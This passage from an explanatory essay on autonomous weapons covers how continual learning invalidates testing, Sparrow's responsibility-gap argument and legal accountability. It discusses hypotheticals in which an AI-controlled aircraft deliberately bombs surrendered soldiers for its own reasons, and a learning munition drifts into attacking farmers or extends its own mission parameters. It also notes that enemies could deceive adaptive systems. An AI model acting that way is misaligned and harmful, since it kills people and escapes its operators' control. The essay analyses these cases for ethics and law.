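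Testing is more useful for software that stays the same. Most AI systems are static, meaning they learn from a fixed set of data before use, but systems with continual learning keep updating afterwards. Suppose a munition passes its tests in March and then learns from each day's footage. By June, the enemy has begun carrying rocket launchers on the flatbed lorries that local farmers use, and the software has learned to associate those lorries with launchers. It now finds more launchers but also attacks more farmers, so the March results no longer show how it behaves.

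An enemy could produce such changes deliberately. Homeland Security News Wire warns that camouflage, deception and electronic warfare can distort what an adaptive system observes and so create weaknesses in how it adapts. It adds that the recent Ukrainian and Russian cases did not involve weapons that learned from the battlefield, so this danger has yet to appear in the public record.

The ICRC says that a state must review a weapon again if learning changes how it selects or engages targets. For software that updates every night, that could mean a review every day. A more practical solution is to retrain the software at a base, test the new version and freeze it before the next mission. The army would adapt more slowly, but it would know which version it was using. In a text of April 2026, quoted by JURIST, the Geneva chair asked states to ensure that a system cannot significantly modify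 its own mission parameters. That would stop a munition from extending its search area, but it is less clear whether it would stop the software from gradually changing what it classifies as a launcher.

### The responsibility gap

If a weapon kills people unlawfully despite reviews and tests, someone should answer for it. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that with sufficiently autonomous weapons there might be nobody to blame. He imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There is no malfunction. The machine may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or wanted revenge for other robots. His argument runs roughly as follows:

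1. A war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians. Anything less treats people like vermin, and it denies their families an answer about who killed them and why.
2. Accidents will happen, but if a weapon typically leaves nobody responsible, it is wrong to use it.
3. A highly autonomous weapon would learn from experience and act on reasons of its own. Unless its programmers were negligent, it would be unfair to blame them for choices they could neither predict nor control.
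4. The commander's orders would influence the weapon's choices without determining them, so blaming the commander would also be unfair.
5. Nobody can meaningfully blame the machine, because blame implies the possibility of punishment, and the machine cannot suffer.
6. No suitable person is left, so armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow compared these machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to bear full responsibility. He conceded that existing autonomous weapons are more like long-range artillery, whose users accept the risk that a shell will go astray. By that reasoning, the commander who sends a Harpy to attack radars is responsible for what it hits. His argument is about much more independent machines, although he expected the speed of combat and the weakness of radio links to push armies towards them.

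*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) objects that it is incoherent to say a machine makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. Child soldiers are a fairly good counterexample, since children make decisions for which adults do not hold them fully responsible.

The argument is weaker where it moves from lack of control to lack of blame. A man who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground does not control which child it bites, but we would still blame him. If a commander knows that a weapon's choices are unpredictable, that is a reason to blame the commander for launching it near civilians. Sparrow's conclusion is more convincing if the commander had good reason to think the weapon safe.

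Other philosophers have tried to close the responsibility gap. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke proposes dividing responsibility along the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance. A minister who had to accept responsibility for every death might insist on better tests. But courts convict people for what they did and knew, and a volunteer cannot take on guilt for an offence that nobody committed.

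### Who would answer under existing law

IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that the law has long dealt with people who use others to cause harm. The law also does not require a commander to control every detail of an attack. A commander who deliberately sends a munition against civilians commits a war crime, just as if he had sent a pilot. Launching the lorry-hunting munitions over the town could also be criminal if he knew what they would do. A careless commander is harder to convict, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, although some tribunals have accepted recklessness. Commanders also answer for crimes by subordinates that they should have prevented, but that doctrine requires a subordinate who committed a crime, which software cannot do.

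An operator who sees refugees on the road and chooses not to abort the attack can be guilty too, and many military codes punish negligence that falls short of a war crime. But the operator is responsible only if the link was working and there was enough time to act. Punishing someone for failing to check twenty drones in 40 seconds would be unjust, and would mainly protect the officers who designed the task.

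Manufacturers may face fraud charges if they conceal failed tests, and a company that knowingly helps an army commit war crimes may share criminal liability for them. Civil claims are harder to win. American law, for example, largely protects a contractor that built equipment to the government's precise specifications and warned the government about known dangers. Families in a foreign war zone also have little chance of obtaining the design records.

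The state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, even if no court can convict an individual. That covers much of the harm for which none of Sparrow's three candidates can be held responsible, but a state can deny the facts, and victims often have no court where they can sue it. A reasonable mistake may not be a violation, in which case the state is not responsible for it either.

| What happened | Who could answer | What remains |
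|---|---|---|
| A commander sent the weapon against civilians | The commander and the state | No new legal gap |
| A commander knew that half the targets would be wrong | Probably the commander, and the state | Proof of what the commander knew |
| An operator saw civilians and chose not to abort | The operator, perhaps superiors, and the state | None, if there was enough time |
| A manufacturer hid failed tests | The company and its managers | Access to records, and legal protection for contractors |
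| The weapon learned a new error after its review | Whoever allowed it to learn without another review | Each person may have known only part of the risk |
| The weapon was well tested and carefully used, but killed a family | The state, if the attack broke the law | Possibly nobody to blame |

The cases in the bottom two rows are the real gap. With a learning weapon, the commander, the operator, the engineers and the certifying authority can all blame one another. This resembles the failure that the Delft philosophers' tracing condition was meant to prevent, and an army can reduce it by naming one officer who must understand each new version and approve its use. Banning weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict would remove many of the remaining cases. The Zaporizhzhia strike is not one of these cases, because people chose the petrol station and could answer for that choice, whatever the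 software did next.

No such remedy exists when the weapon was used carefully, but this problem is not unique to machines. People decided to fire on the Iranian airliner in 1988, and no court martial followed. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability. States could make such payments compulsory for deaths caused by autonomous weapons, as they did in 1972 for damage on the ground from falling satellites, which the launching state must pay for regardless of fault. Families would then receive compensation, and governments would have a financial reason to prevent errors. This would probably not satisfy Sparrow, because there would still be no person who could explain to the families why the weapon killed their relatives.
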